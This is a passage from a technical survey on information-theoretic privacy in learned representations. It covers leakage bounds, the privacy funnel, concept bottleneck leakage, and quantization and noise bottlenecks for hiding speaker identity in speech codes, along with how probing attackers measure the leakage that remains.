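An attacker who guesses the age group from the diagnosis is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% without the code. A better encoder would not help, because any code from which the recipient can read the diagnosis without error reveals at least as much about age as the diagnosis does, by the data processing inequality.

For any code that gives the task variable exactly, the leakage splits into two parts:

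I(Z;S) = I(Y;S) + I(Z;S|Y).

The first part comes from the correlation, and no encoder can reduce it. The second part, the conditional leakage, is what the code reveals about age among patients with the same diagnosis. It cannot exceed the spare capacity. Narrowing the code until it holds only the diagnosis reduces the second part to zero and leaves the total leakage at 0.53 bits.

Narrowing the bottleneck further lowers the leakage only by hurting task performance. Suppose the encoder outputs the wrong diagnosis 10% of the time, at random. The rate falls from 1 bit to 0.53 and the leakage from 0.53 bits to 0.32, so leakage per bit of rate rises from 0.53 to 0.60. The same thing happens with continuous data. Suppose the input and the attribute are each a single number, jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds Gaussian noise. By a formula from Asoodeh and Calmon, a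 one-bit code leaks 0.67 bits, and a 0.1-bit code leaks 0.08 bits, or 0.8 bits per bit of rate.

A weaker form of the minimality result still holds when factors are correlated. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) shows that a minimal code for one factor is unaffected by the others once that factor is known. In the hospital example, the code contains no information about age among patients with the same diagnosis. That may be enough for a hospital if the recipient will learn the diagnosis anyway, but not if the aim is to keep the recipient from guessing the patient's age.

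### The privacy funnel

If a rate limit cannot reliably find the attribute, the designer can put the attribute into the objective. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, proposed to

minimize I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R.

Here the code must keep at least R bits about the input, whereas a bottleneck allows at most R. The objective selects the bits that reveal least about S. Makhdoumi and colleagues call this the "opposite optimization" to the information bottleneck. If S were the task variable in a bottleneck, the best code would follow the upper of the two leakage curves, while the funnel's solution follows the lower one.

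The algorithm starts with a separate code symbol for every possible input. At each step, it merges the pair of symbols that reduces the leakage most without going below R bits. It stops when every remaining merger would go below that limit. Because the problem is not convex, choosing the best merger at each step may not produce the best final code.

Low leakage also provably limits attackers with other goals. A real attacker may care only about how often a guess is right, not about the logarithmic penalty behind mutual information. For any penalty whose size never exceeds L, the average gain from seeing the code is at most 2√2 L √I(S;Z), with I(S;Z) measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The square root makes this guarantee loose. With a leakage of 0.01 bits, the bound still allows an attacker's accuracy to rise by 24 percentage points. For an attribute with two equally likely values, direct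 calculation shows that the rise can be at most about 6 points.

The privacy funnel measures utility by how much information about the input the code keeps, which suits a designer who does not know what the recipient will do with the data. When the task is known, this measure can mislead, because a code may keep many harmless bits about the input and lose the few that the task needs. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) adapts the funnel to neural networks for face recognition.

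### When a code can be useful and leak nothing

The strictest version of the funnel requires I(S;Z) = 0. In *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) call this condition perfect privacy and work out what a code can keep under it. When there are finitely many possible inputs, each code symbol changes the recipient's probabilities for them. The code leaks nothing about the attribute if these changes never alter the attribute's probabilities.

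Their worked example has four inputs, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The attribute has two values, and the chance of the first one, given each input, is 30%, 80%, 50% and 40%. Averaged over all inputs, that chance is 46.25%. The best code has three symbols, each compatible with exactly two inputs:

| Symbol | Possible inputs, with their probabilities | Chance of the attribute's first value |
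|---|---|---|
| 1 | first (67.5%), second (32.5%) | 46.25% |
| 2 | first (18.75%), third (81.25%) | 46.25% |
| 3 | second (15.6%), fourth (84.4%) | 46.25% |

To get these proportions, the encoder makes some random choices. For instance, it sends the first input as symbol 1 about 94% of the time and as symbol 2 otherwise. The recipient learns 0.91 of the input's 1.75 bits and nothing about the attribute. The leakage identity limits the rate of a zero-leakage code to H(X|S), which is 1.31 bits here, so the true maximum is well below that limit.

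The calculation is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A code that leaks nothing about the attribute but still reveals something about the input exists exactly when some nonzero change v in the input probabilities leaves the attribute's probabilities the same, or P(S|X)v = 0. Such a change always exists when there are more possible inputs than attribute values, but never when the input has only two values and correlates with the attribute.

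For the code to be useful for a task, the same change must alter the probabilities of the task variable, so that P(Y|X)v ≠ 0. The encoder can then use two symbols, one that shifts the input probabilities slightly in the direction of v and one that shifts them the opposite way. Both leave the recipient's beliefs about S unchanged but lead to different beliefs about Y. Zhong and colleagues state a stricter condition that is sufficient but not necessary for a useful code.

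In the hospital example, an encoder that receives only the diagnosis fails this test. The diagnosis has two values and correlates with age, so any code that carries information about the diagnosis also leaks information about age. An encoder that also receives the age group can do better. *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* (2023) gives a linear program for this setting, and in the hospital example the resulting code carries at most 0.2 bits about the diagnosis.

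The best code reports the diagnosis for the 10% of patients whose diagnosis and age group disagree, and for one in nine of the rest, which is another 10% of all patients. It sends a blank for the remaining 80%. Each reported diagnosis is then equally likely to come from an older or a younger patient. A recipient who guesses when the code is blank gets the diagnosis right 60% of the time. No encoder with zero leakage can do better, whatever its input, so removing the attribute completely lowers accuracy from 100% to 60%, where chance is 50%. A similar conflict arises when the aim is only to defeat linear predictors.

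Removing an attribute can sacrifice much less task information when the input contains task information unrelated to the attribute. Zhong and colleagues tested a case with four equally likely inputs in two pairs. The attribute reveals which pair an input belongs to, but not which member it is. The task depends on both. A one-bit code that gives only the member leaks nothing about the attribute and keeps about 78% of what the input reveals about the task. One bit is also the critical rate in this example, above which allowing more bits no longer improves a code with zero leakage.

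Over most of the range tested, three standard bottleneck methods run on the same data leaked about as much information about the attribute as they kept about the task. The paper's own method, which required zero leakage, reduced it to the limit of numerical precision with a moderate loss of utility. Harmless and revealing bits were available at the same rate, and nothing in the standard methods favored the harmless ones.

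All of these exact solutions require the designer to know the probability of each input and the probabilities of the attribute and task values given that input. A large survey might provide good estimates when the data have only a few categories, but nobody can list these probabilities for all possible recordings of speech. When the inputs are continuous, useful codes with zero leakage may not exist. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if the input and the attribute are two correlated, jointly Gaussian numbers, an encoder that sees only the input must either leak or send nothing.

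Errors in the assumed probabilities also cause leakage. Suppose the hospital designs its code for 90% agreement between diagnosis and age group, then uses it at a clinic where they agree for only 80% of patients. The encoder still reports the diagnosis of every patient whose diagnosis and age group disagree, and of one in nine of the others. This would leak nothing at 90% agreement, but at the clinic, 69% of the reported diagnoses come from patients whose diagnosis and age group disagree. An attacker who knows this can guess the age group that doesn't match each reported diagnosis and be right 69% of the time.

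## Limiting width, adding noise and quantizing

Nobody knows the exact probabilities for speech or photographs, so engineers build a limit into a network and rely on training to determine what information gets through. They give the representation few dimensions, add noise to it, or replace it with entries from a codebook. Using few dimensions does not usefully limit the number of bits. Noise and codebooks can limit it, but in working systems the limit is usually far above the few bits needed to identify a speaker.

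### Few dimensions can hold many bits

A real number has infinitely many digits, so in principle a single dimension without noise can hold any amount of information. An encoder could put a sentence in the first thousand decimal places and the speaker's name in the next fifty. Computers store numbers with finite precision, but that still leaves room for extra information. Suppose a network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether a bird has black wings, and values of 0.5 or more count as yes. The yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. The standard 32-bit format has 2²³, or about 8 million, different values between 0.5 and 1, so the exact value of a "yes" could carry another 23 bits.

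Networks probably don't often learn to pack unrelated facts into distant digits, and narrowing AutoVC's code did remove information. But this depends on what is easy to learn in training, so it isn't guaranteed. Width is also a poor guide to leakage when comparing different networks. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested four pretrained networks that turn sound into a list of numbers for detecting events such as alarms and coughs. A simple classifier learned to recognize five speakers from one two-second clip each. It was most accurate with the narrowest representation, CLAP's 512 numbers, reaching 72% where chance is 20%. Accuracy was 52% with PANNs' 2,048 numbers and 43% with YAMNet's 1,024. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, and the test included only five speakers.

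### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from an image, such as "black wings", and then predicts a label, such as the bird's species, from the layer that holds those concepts. People can inspect and correct that layer. For example, a radiologist could change the model's prediction about whether an X-ray shows bone spurs. In the simplest version, the layer has one number per concept, so it looks like a tight bottleneck.

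In concept-based models, the unwanted attribute is anything other than the concept itself. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage into Ĉ, the model's representation of a true concept C. Task leakage occurs when Ĉ contains more information than C about the label Y, or I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). Inter-concept leakage occurs when Ĉ contains more information than C about some other concept.

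Almudévar and colleagues tested for such leakage by giving models incomplete lists of concepts. In one dataset, a robot arm holds an object and the task is to name the object's shape. The researchers left out the arm's horizontal position, which they treated as relevant to the task, and its vertical position, which they treated as irrelevant. The ordinary concept bottleneck model got the shape right 99.9% of the time, while variants that reduce each concept to yes or no before predicting the label got it right 24% of the time. Most of the ordinary model's accuracy must therefore have come from information that the concepts don't contain.

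A more direct measurement uses two classifiers. One predicts the arm's position from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the concepts and the representation together. The difference between their results measures how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the position. For the horizontal position, the reduction was 35.0% in a network trained without concepts and 28.1% in the concept bottleneck model. For the vertical position, it was 11.3% and 7.4%. Training on concepts therefore removed only some of the extra information, even when that information was of no use to the task. In one of the yes-or-no variants, the representation still reduced uncertainty about the horizontal position by 28.2%, although the model's predictions could not use this information.

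As a remedy, Almudévar and colleagues propose penalizing I(Z;X|C). The encoder adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to each number, and the penalty is on the squared distance between the number before noise and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The number for black wings should therefore be near 3 for every picture of a black-winged bird.

The noise is essential because without it, the encoder could signal some other fact by shifting a number by a millionth, and the squared distance would be only a trillionth. The noise makes a shift that small practically unreadable, and a shift large enough to read results in a noticeable penalty.

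On the robot arm images, strengthening the penalty had these effects:

| Model | Horizontal position retained | Vertical position retained | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

Even the weak penalty removed the vertical position, as the theory predicts for an attribute irrelevant to the task. The horizontal position disappeared only once accuracy had fallen to about the level achievable from the concepts alone. The zeros show that these particular classifiers found nothing, which does not establish independence.

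Removing unwanted attributes was harder with photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the strongest penalty reduced the retained information about left-out attributes only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for such varied images. A designer also has to choose the penalty's strength without seeing these percentages, because in real use nobody has labels for the left-out attributes.

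Leakage scores for such models need careful reading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports nearly zero leakage for energy-based concept models, compared with task leakage of 0.05 for ordinary concept models. But its score covers only the concept predictions, and the energy-based model predicts the label from the image by another route. Almudévar and colleagues examined the whole representation of an energy-based model on images of simple coloured shapes and found that it retained 47.1% of the left-out information relevant to the task, slightly more than a network trained without concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) also found in synthetic tests that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier used to compute it.

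Espinosa Zarlenga objects to trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model whose list omits "scales" will struggle to recognize reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga instead proposes permitting leakage but training the model to predict the right label when a person has set all the concepts by hand. This addresses a problem that Almudévar and colleagues observed, that correcting several concepts in an ordinary concept bottleneck model can increase its errors. But it doesn't help someone who wants to remove an attribute, because it treats leaked information as benign if it improves the predictions, and an unwanted attribute may improve them.

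### Noise with a price on every bit

Noise limits information because a recipient can't distinguish values that differ by much less than the noise. If a dimension has variance P before the encoder adds Gaussian noise of variance N, it carries at most

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

A signal with the same variance as the noise can carry up to half a bit, and one with 15 times the variance of the noise can carry up to 2 bits. But if nothing restricts the scale of the encoder's output, training can make the signal's variance P so large that the noise has little effect.

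The variational information bottleneck solves this by penalizing both a strong signal and weak noise. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every dimension, and a random draw from that Gaussian distribution becomes the representation. The training loss is

task loss + β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For one dimension,

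KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

in nats. It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and a dimension where this holds for every input contains pure noise. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 costs 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits.

The KL term, averaged over all inputs, equals the rate plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the standard Gaussian. A divergence is never negative, so the averaged KL term is an upper bound on the rate and therefore on the leakage of any attribute. Training can lower this bound directly, unlike the number of dimensions.

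### Separating the words from the voice

In *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024) applied this method to eight versions of the speech encoders Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small network to compress each frame of the output into a code of 128 noisy numbers. The task loss measured transcription errors, so the code should keep the text and lose everything else. They then trained a second network to produce a separate code for the other information needed for a chosen task, such as recognizing emotion.

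The researchers trained classifiers to identify 24 speakers and their gender from the text code:

| Representation | Speaker accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder output | 90–100% | 99–100% |
| Text code | 5–7% | 51–56% |
| Chance | 4% | 50% |

The text code preserved the words. With a new linear classifier on each representation, the text code gave a lower word error rate than the original output for five encoders. Four of these had no earlier training on transcription, and the fifth, Whisper, performed poorly under this test. For the other three encoders, the error rate rose by 1 to 3 percentage points.

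An experiment with one of the encoders provides about the clearest evidence available that limiting bits is different from limiting dimensions. At the same code width, adding the KL penalty reduced the accuracy of speaker identification from 90% to 7% and of gender identification from 91% to 55%. It also raised the word error rate from 34% to 48%.

Classifiers predicted gender from several encoders' text codes with 55% or 56% accuracy, while guessing would rarely score above 53% on 1,000 test clips. Mohebbi and colleagues' description of the text code's results as random is therefore slightly too strong. The remaining traces are small, but a stronger attacker than these small classifiers might find more.

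The theoretical bound also doesn't cover the finished system, because the researchers drop the noise after training and use the mean μ as the representation. The KL term bounds only the rate of the noisy code, so it doesn't limit what a recipient can learn from μ, and differences that the noise used to hide become readable. The classifiers in the table still recovered little from these means, which is reassuring empirical evidence.

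Leaving the noise in would not fully solve the problem for an attribute that stays constant throughout a recording. Suppose the speaker's voice shifts one dimension by an amount whose variance across speakers is a hundredth of the noise variance. A single frame then reveals at most 0.007 bits about the speaker. But a minute of speech at 50 frames a second has 3,000 frames. If the noise is independent in each frame, averaging them reduces the noise variance 3,000-fold, and the average can reveal about 2.5 bits.

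The strength of the penalty, β, must also be chosen carefully. When Mohebbi and colleagues fixed β at 0.3 or less, acoustic information remained in the text code, and when they fixed it at 0.5 or more, the code became useless for transcription. Raising β gradually from 0.1 to 1 during training avoided both problems, because the network could learn to transcribe before the penalty became strong.

The same penalty removed much less when the task depended on the voice. Classifiers given codes trained to recognize emotion identified the speaker 17% to 52% of the time, depending on the encoder, and the gender 65% to 84% of the time. Emotion affects pitch and loudness, which also differ between speakers. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports a harder case, in which the representation had to identify the speaker while hiding gender, age and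 accent. A bottleneck design reduced the leakage in several cases but made speaker verification much worse, and nonlinear probes still recovered some of the hidden attributes.

Mohebbi and colleagues also probed the content codes of SpeechSplit and of FACodec, the codec behind NaturalSpeech 3. Speaker accuracy was at or below chance, but the linear probe for text also failed on these codes, with a word error rate of 100%. Both systems can rebuild speech with the help of the codes, so the codes presumably contain the words in a form that the probe couldn't decode. They may also still contain speaker information, so the low speaker accuracy is little evidence of whether that information was removed.

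### Codebooks

Vector quantization replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry in a codebook. With K entries, each step carries at most log₂ K bits, so a recording of T steps carries at most T log₂ K bits. This limit holds regardless of how the network was trained, even if its numbers have unlimited precision, because someone who knows the codebook learns only which entry the encoder chose at each step.

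Choosing the nearest entry is a jump, so it has no useful gradient for training. The usual solution is to pretend during training that quantization did nothing and pass the gradient straight through to the encoder. If h is the encoder's vector and q the chosen entry, a typical loss is

task loss + ‖sg[h] − q‖² + β ‖h − sg[q]‖²,

where sg[·] marks a quantity that the term treats as fixed. The middle term moves codebook entries towards the vectors they replace, and the last keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook. The entries settle at the centres of clusters, much as in the classic k-means algorithm. No term in this loss mentions the speaker or charges for the bits in use, because the size of the codebook sets the ceiling in advance.

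*Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) compared narrow, noisy and quantized layers in the same system. As in AutoVC, the decoder received the speaker's identity separately. The researchers averaged each code over time and trained networks with 2,048 hidden units to identify the speaker and gender from the average. Other networks predicted the speech sound, or phoneme, in each frame.

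The narrow layer discarded the least, and both speaker and phonemes remained easy to predict. The noisy layer separated them better but lost a lot of phonetic detail along with the speaker information. At the same KL value, narrower noisy layers lost less information than wider ones. Chorowski and colleagues suggest that a wider layer needs more noise to reach that value, and that this noise hides more of the signal. With quantization, speaker accuracy fell close to 0% and gender accuracy close to 50%, while phoneme accuracy stayed between roughly 50% and 60%.

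The rate limit can't explain this result by itself. The default code used 14 bits per step and 50 steps a second, or 700 bits a second, which is enough to identify one of 1,000 speakers 70 times every second. A more likely explanation is that vectors for different phonemes were far apart, while different voices shifted them only slightly, so rounding to the nearest entry erased the shifts. This fits the finding that most of the speaker information disappeared at the rounding step. The system's input features also helped, because they discard most of the pitch.

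Rounding doesn't erase a shift completely, though. Near the boundary between two entries, a slightly different voice produces a different entry some of the time. Suppose Alice's vectors round to the first of two entries 52% of the time and Bob's do so 48% of the time. One step gives an attacker about 0.001 bits of information about who is speaking. Over 3,000 independent steps, or a minute of speech, Alice would produce that entry about 120 more times than Bob, and an attacker who counted its occurrences could identify the speaker about 98.6% of the time.

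Chorowski and colleagues measured accuracy on the training data, which would normally exaggerate leakage, so their near-zero score is impressive. But averaging the codes discards their order and much of the detail in how often each entry occurs, so an attacker given the whole sequence would be a harder test.

### A trained attacker against smaller codebooks

A network trained to recognize speech sounds can still retain information about the speaker in its internal features. Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022), in *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?*, cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier used a speech recognizer's features to identify speakers among 921 people with 96.8% accuracy. A VoicePrivacy baseline used those features to represent what was said.

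Champion and colleagues added a codebook to a recognizer of this kind and converted everyone's speech to the same target voice. They then trained a speaker recognizer on speech converted in the same way and used it as the attacker. On VCTK, a collection of recordings by many English speakers, the version built on wav2vec2 features gave these results:

| System | EER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
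| No quantization | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| 48 codebook entries | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| 48 entries and noise added to the pitch | 40.8% | 10.3% |

Quantization more than doubled the EER and raised the word error rate by 2.2 percentage points. Adding noise to the pitch produced a further increase in EER almost as large, with little effect on word errors. The pitch curve bypasses the codebook and reveals a lot about the speaker. In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026), a classifier identified speakers from the pitch curve alone with 78.7% accuracy.

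The 40.8% result, which is close to the ideal of 50%, depends on the recordings used. The same system with quantization and pitch noise reached only 23.4% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Champion and colleagues point out that each LibriSpeech reader recorded long sessions with little variation, which makes recordings by the same person easier to match.

The quality of the encoder affects how much a small codebook increases word errors. An earlier version of the system used simple spectral features instead of wav2vec2. With 64 entries, it reached an EER of 30.0% on VCTK, but its word error rate rose from 19.1% to 29.1%. A more capable encoder can apparently sort speech sounds into few categories with fewer word errors.

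These results combine leakage through the codebook with leakage through the pitch. To isolate the codebook, Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022), in *Anonymisation de parole par quantification vectorielle*, trained an attacker on the content code itself. They varied the number of entries and tested on LibriSpeech:

| Codebook entries | Bits per step | EER, women | EER, men | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
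| No quantization | No set limit | 9.3% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 17.9% | 18.3% | 7.2% |
| 256 | 8 | 19.2% | 19.6% | 7.6% |
| 128 | 7 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 8.5% |
| 48 | 5.6 | 22.0% | 22.6% | 8.7% |
| 32 | 5 | 25.6% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 30.0% | 32.4% | 15.9% |

Introducing even a large codebook raised the EER substantially, which again suggests that rounding has an effect apart from the rate. Reducing the codebook from 1,024 entries to 16 raised the EER by another 12 to 14 points. With 16 entries, the code had fewer symbols than English has phonemes, and the word error rate was nearly three times as high as without quantization. The attacker still did far better than chance. Even 4 bits per step can carry the speaker's identity, because two steps have enough capacity to identify one of the 29 people enrolled in the test, and a recording has hundreds of steps.

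This result is hard to reconcile with the near-zero speaker accuracy that Chorowski and colleagues found. The two systems differ in training, input and codebook size, so the comparison is imperfect, but the attackers probably account for much of the difference. Chorowski and colleagues' attacker used an average of the codes, while Champion and colleagues' attacker learned from 460 hours of speech which patterns in the sequence identify a speaker. Champion and colleagues' figures are therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker can do, though they cover only one attacker design.

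Quantization may still be the best of these limits for speech. The thesis *Anonymizing Speech* (Champion, 2023) concludes that quantization significantly improved privacy and produced more natural-sounding speech than noise-based alternatives did.

Rounding each number to a few bits works on the same principle as a codebook. *Mixed-Precision Information Bottlenecks for On-Device Trait-State Disentanglement in Bipolar Agitation Detection* (2026) uses low-precision numbers to detect agitation from speech while hiding the speaker's identity. Its code has 128 bits, far more than the 6.9 needed to identify one of the 120 speakers in its test. The paper estimates that only 0.89 bits of information about identity leak, and it reports an equal error rate of 42%. Still, 0.89 bits is nearly as much as an observer would learn from the speaker's sex in a balanced group, and the paper attributes the remaining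 leakage mainly to gender and age.

### Which codebooks carry the speaker's traits

Many audio codecs, which compress sound for transmission or for use in speech language models, use several codebooks in sequence. The first gives a rough approximation of each frame, and each later one encodes the error left by those before it. Dropping the later codebooks lowers the rate without retraining, so one might hope to keep the words and remove the speaker's identity by using only the first few.

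*Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 17 such codecs. The researchers rebuilt recordings from the first codebook alone, then from the first two, and so on up to the full stack. They used existing classifiers to predict traits such as sex, age, accent and emotion from each version, and measured how often the predictions matched those for the original recording, correcting for chance agreement. A trait's depth is the point in the stack where this agreement reaches 90% of its value with all codebooks. For example, a trait that reaches that level at the third of eight codebooks is two of the seven steps from first to last, so its depth is 2/7, or 29%.

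On average, sex had the shallowest depth. Fluency (hesitations and stuttering) came next, at roughly 30% to 40% of the stack. Accent and emotion needed more codebooks, and age and voice quality needed the most. Keeping only the early codebooks would therefore tend to obscure a speaker's age before their sex. This makes sense if sex can be recovered from broad cues such as average pitch, which even a rough approximation preserves.

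The number of frames per second also matters. One codec in the study has 25- and 50-frame versions, and the early codebooks of the faster one preserved more information about all seven traits. A second pair, at 12.5 and 25 frames per second, showed the same pattern for most traits. With codebooks of the same size, doubling the frame rate doubles the number of bits available per second, so a limit on bits per frame limits the total rate only if the frame rate is fixed too.

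Depth is a relative measure, so a codec can have a shallow depth for a trait that it preserves badly even with every codebook. The classifiers were also not trained on reconstructed speech, so if they fail to recover a trait from the early codebooks, the cause could be poor sound quality, and an attacker trained on those codes might still succeed. If the classifiers do recover the trait, the early codebooks must contain the information, because the decoder has no other source.

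Some developers try to reserve the first codebook for the words by training it to match the output of another speech model, such as HuBERT. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) looked for speaker identity in SpeechTokenizer, a codec trained this way. They averaged the codes within each of 720 recordings by 24 speakers and plotted the averages. Recordings by the same speaker hardly clustered in the first codebook, clustered strongly in the fourth and clustered somewhat in the eighth and last. An estimate of mutual information agreed with the plots.

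Lee and colleagues found that the first codebooks of codecs trained this way preserved, on average, more information about most traits than those of other codecs, despite the apparently successful division of labour. The two groups of codecs also differed in other ways, so the training method may not be the cause. The plots also discarded the order of the codes by averaging them, as Chorowski and colleagues' probes did. A classifier given speech rebuilt from a first codebook can therefore detect the speaker's sex or accent even when a plot shows almost no speaker information in that codebook.

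## Measuring what is left in a representation

If a probe identifies speakers from a content code better than chance, on recordings it was not trained on, the code leaks information about the speaker. The probe computes its guess from the code, so by the data processing inequality the guess cannot contain information about the speaker that the code lacks. A failed probe proves much less, because a different classifier may succeed on the same code. Changing the classifier can move the result from near chance to almost perfect identification. These experiments can therefore put a lower bound on the leakage but not an upper bound.

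### Why a probe can miss information

*Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens* (Liang, Li and Lee, 2026) tested several recognizers on tokens from EnCodec, a codec that represents sound with a stack of codebooks. EnCodec is meant to preserve the voice, so a good attacker should be able to identify the speaker from its tokens. Each recognizer was trained on 1,211 speakers, then tested on whether it could tell if two recordings came from the same person, using speakers who were not in the training set.

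| Input | Recognizer | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral features of the original speech | ECAPA-TDNN | 2.21% |
| Spectral features of the decoded speech | ECAPA-TDNN | 2.57% |
| Tokens | ResNet34 | 7.55% |
| Tokens | ECAPA-TDNN | 3.38% |
| Tokens | ECAPA-TDNN with a teacher | 2.25% |

EnCodec's decoder computes speech from the tokens alone, so the tokens contain at least as much speaker information as the decoded speech. Yet ECAPA-TDNN, a standard speaker recognizer, did worse on the tokens. It caught up when Liang and colleagues also trained it to imitate another recognizer that received the spectral features of the same recording. Ordinary training had therefore not taught the network to use information that was already in the tokens.

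ResNet34 did badly for a different reason. It treats its input as an image and relies on patterns among neighbouring frequency bands. Shuffling the bands of ordinary spectral features raised its EER from 2.58% to 4.96%. Shuffling the dimensions of the tokens made almost no difference, which suggests that there were no useful patterns among neighbouring dimensions. A probe can therefore have plenty of capacity and still fail because its structure does not suit the representation.

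A rate limit also appears to hide the speaker less well when the recognizer is better trained. With 5,994 training speakers and a stronger teacher, the recognizer reached an EER of 1.05% at 24,000 bits per second, 3.06% at 3,000 and 9.24% at 1,500. An earlier system had an EER of 8.87% at 3,000 and 19.32% at 1,500. Lowering the rate does hide the speaker to some extent, but less than the earlier results suggested.

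Averaging a code over time, as some of the earlier probes did, can hide the speaker completely. If one speaker's code alternates between −1 and 1 while another's stays at 0, both average to 0. ECAPA-TDNN learns which frames to weight most heavily and computes their spread as well as their mean, so it could distinguish these two speakers.

A score is evidence of leakage only if it beats the accuracy possible without the representation. With 40 equally common speakers, guessing is right 2.5% of the time, but if one person made 30% of the recordings, always naming that person would be right 30% of the time. In a small test, a score can also beat this baseline by luck. On 200 recordings by 40 equally common speakers, guessing gets five right on average, but it gets ten or more right about 3% of the time.

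The result also depends on what the test holds out. A classifier with one output per speaker must train on the people it will later identify, so a test can hold out only some of their recordings. Such a classifier may succeed by recognizing a microphone or room that one person's recordings share. A recognizer that compares pairs of recordings can be tested on entirely new speakers, which shows whether it has learned something general about voices. It may still match rooms rather than voices if both recordings come from the same session. An attacker could exploit that too, but only while the person keeps recording in the same place.

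The best recognizer for ordinary speech is not always the best attacker. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) compared ECAPA-TDNN with a much older statistical method on conversations that had passed through several codecs. For one version of WavTokenizer, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 16.1% and the older method 2.4%. For FocalCodec, ECAPA-TDNN did better, at 4% to 11% against 14% to 27%. Okocha and Grant, who wanted codecs to preserve identity, concluded that a weak recognizer can hide the loss of identity. For privacy, the lower EER matters, whichever recognizer produced it. Testing WavTokenizer with ECAPA-TDNN alone would have made it look much safer than it was, although the older method may have been matching recording conditions as well as voices.

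### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality, which gave the minimum leakage figures for earlier experiments, follows from a short argument. Suppose there are M equally likely speakers and the attacker is wrong with probability e. Someone who has seen the attacker's guess and wants to know the true speaker must first learn whether the guess is right. On average, this takes at most

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

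bits. If the guess is wrong, identifying the speaker among the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. The uncertainty H(S|Z) that remains after seeing the code is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂(M − 1). Subtracting this from the original uncertainty, log₂ M, gives

I(S;Z) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1).

With 40 speakers, an attacker who is right half the time shows that at least 1.68 of the 5.32 bits leak. At 2.5% accuracy, which is chance, the minimum is zero. The true leakage can be higher because a better attacker may exist, and because the formula treats all the other speakers as equally likely when a guess is wrong.

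Other methods try to estimate mutual information directly. Two popular ones, MINE and contrastive predictive coding, train a network to raise a lower bound, ideally until it is close to the true value. If the network is too weak, the bound stays low, just as a weak probe's accuracy does.

Sample size also sets a limit that no network can overcome. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information from N samples cannot exceed the order of ln N if it must hold for every distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result in terms of the number of samples needed, which grows exponentially with the mutual information. A million samples can certify at most about 20 bits.

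Mutual information compares real pairs, such as a recording and its own code, with pairs shuffled at random. To certify 20 bits, a method must in effect show that fewer than one in a million shuffled pairs could be mistaken for a real one. If it samples fewer than a million shuffled pairs, it cannot rule out that pairs resembling real ones exist but were missing from the sample.

This limit hardly matters for identifying one of 40 speakers, which takes only 5.32 bits, but it matters a great deal for the rate, because certifying from samples alone that a code carries 100 bits about a recording would take about 2¹⁰⁰ samples. Nobody can therefore measure leakage by estimating the two large terms of the leakage identity and subtracting. A known codebook size or noise level caps the rate without sampling, but the cap is usually too loose to prove that leakage is low.

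### Recovering the source speaker from converted speech

Zhang and colleagues built TRIDENT, an attack on seven voice conversion systems, to help investigators trace fraudsters who disguise their voices. A privacy attacker would also want to identify the person behind a disguised voice. TRIDENT starts from a trained ECAPA-TDNN and learns to recognize the source speaker in converted speech. Its training data came from 9,583 speakers and included about 600,000 conversions by each system.

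Two additional branches help during training. One learns to identify the conversion system, since each system distorts the source voice differently. The other learns to recognize the target speaker, whose voice dominates the converted speech, and a penalty discourages the main network from making the same prediction.

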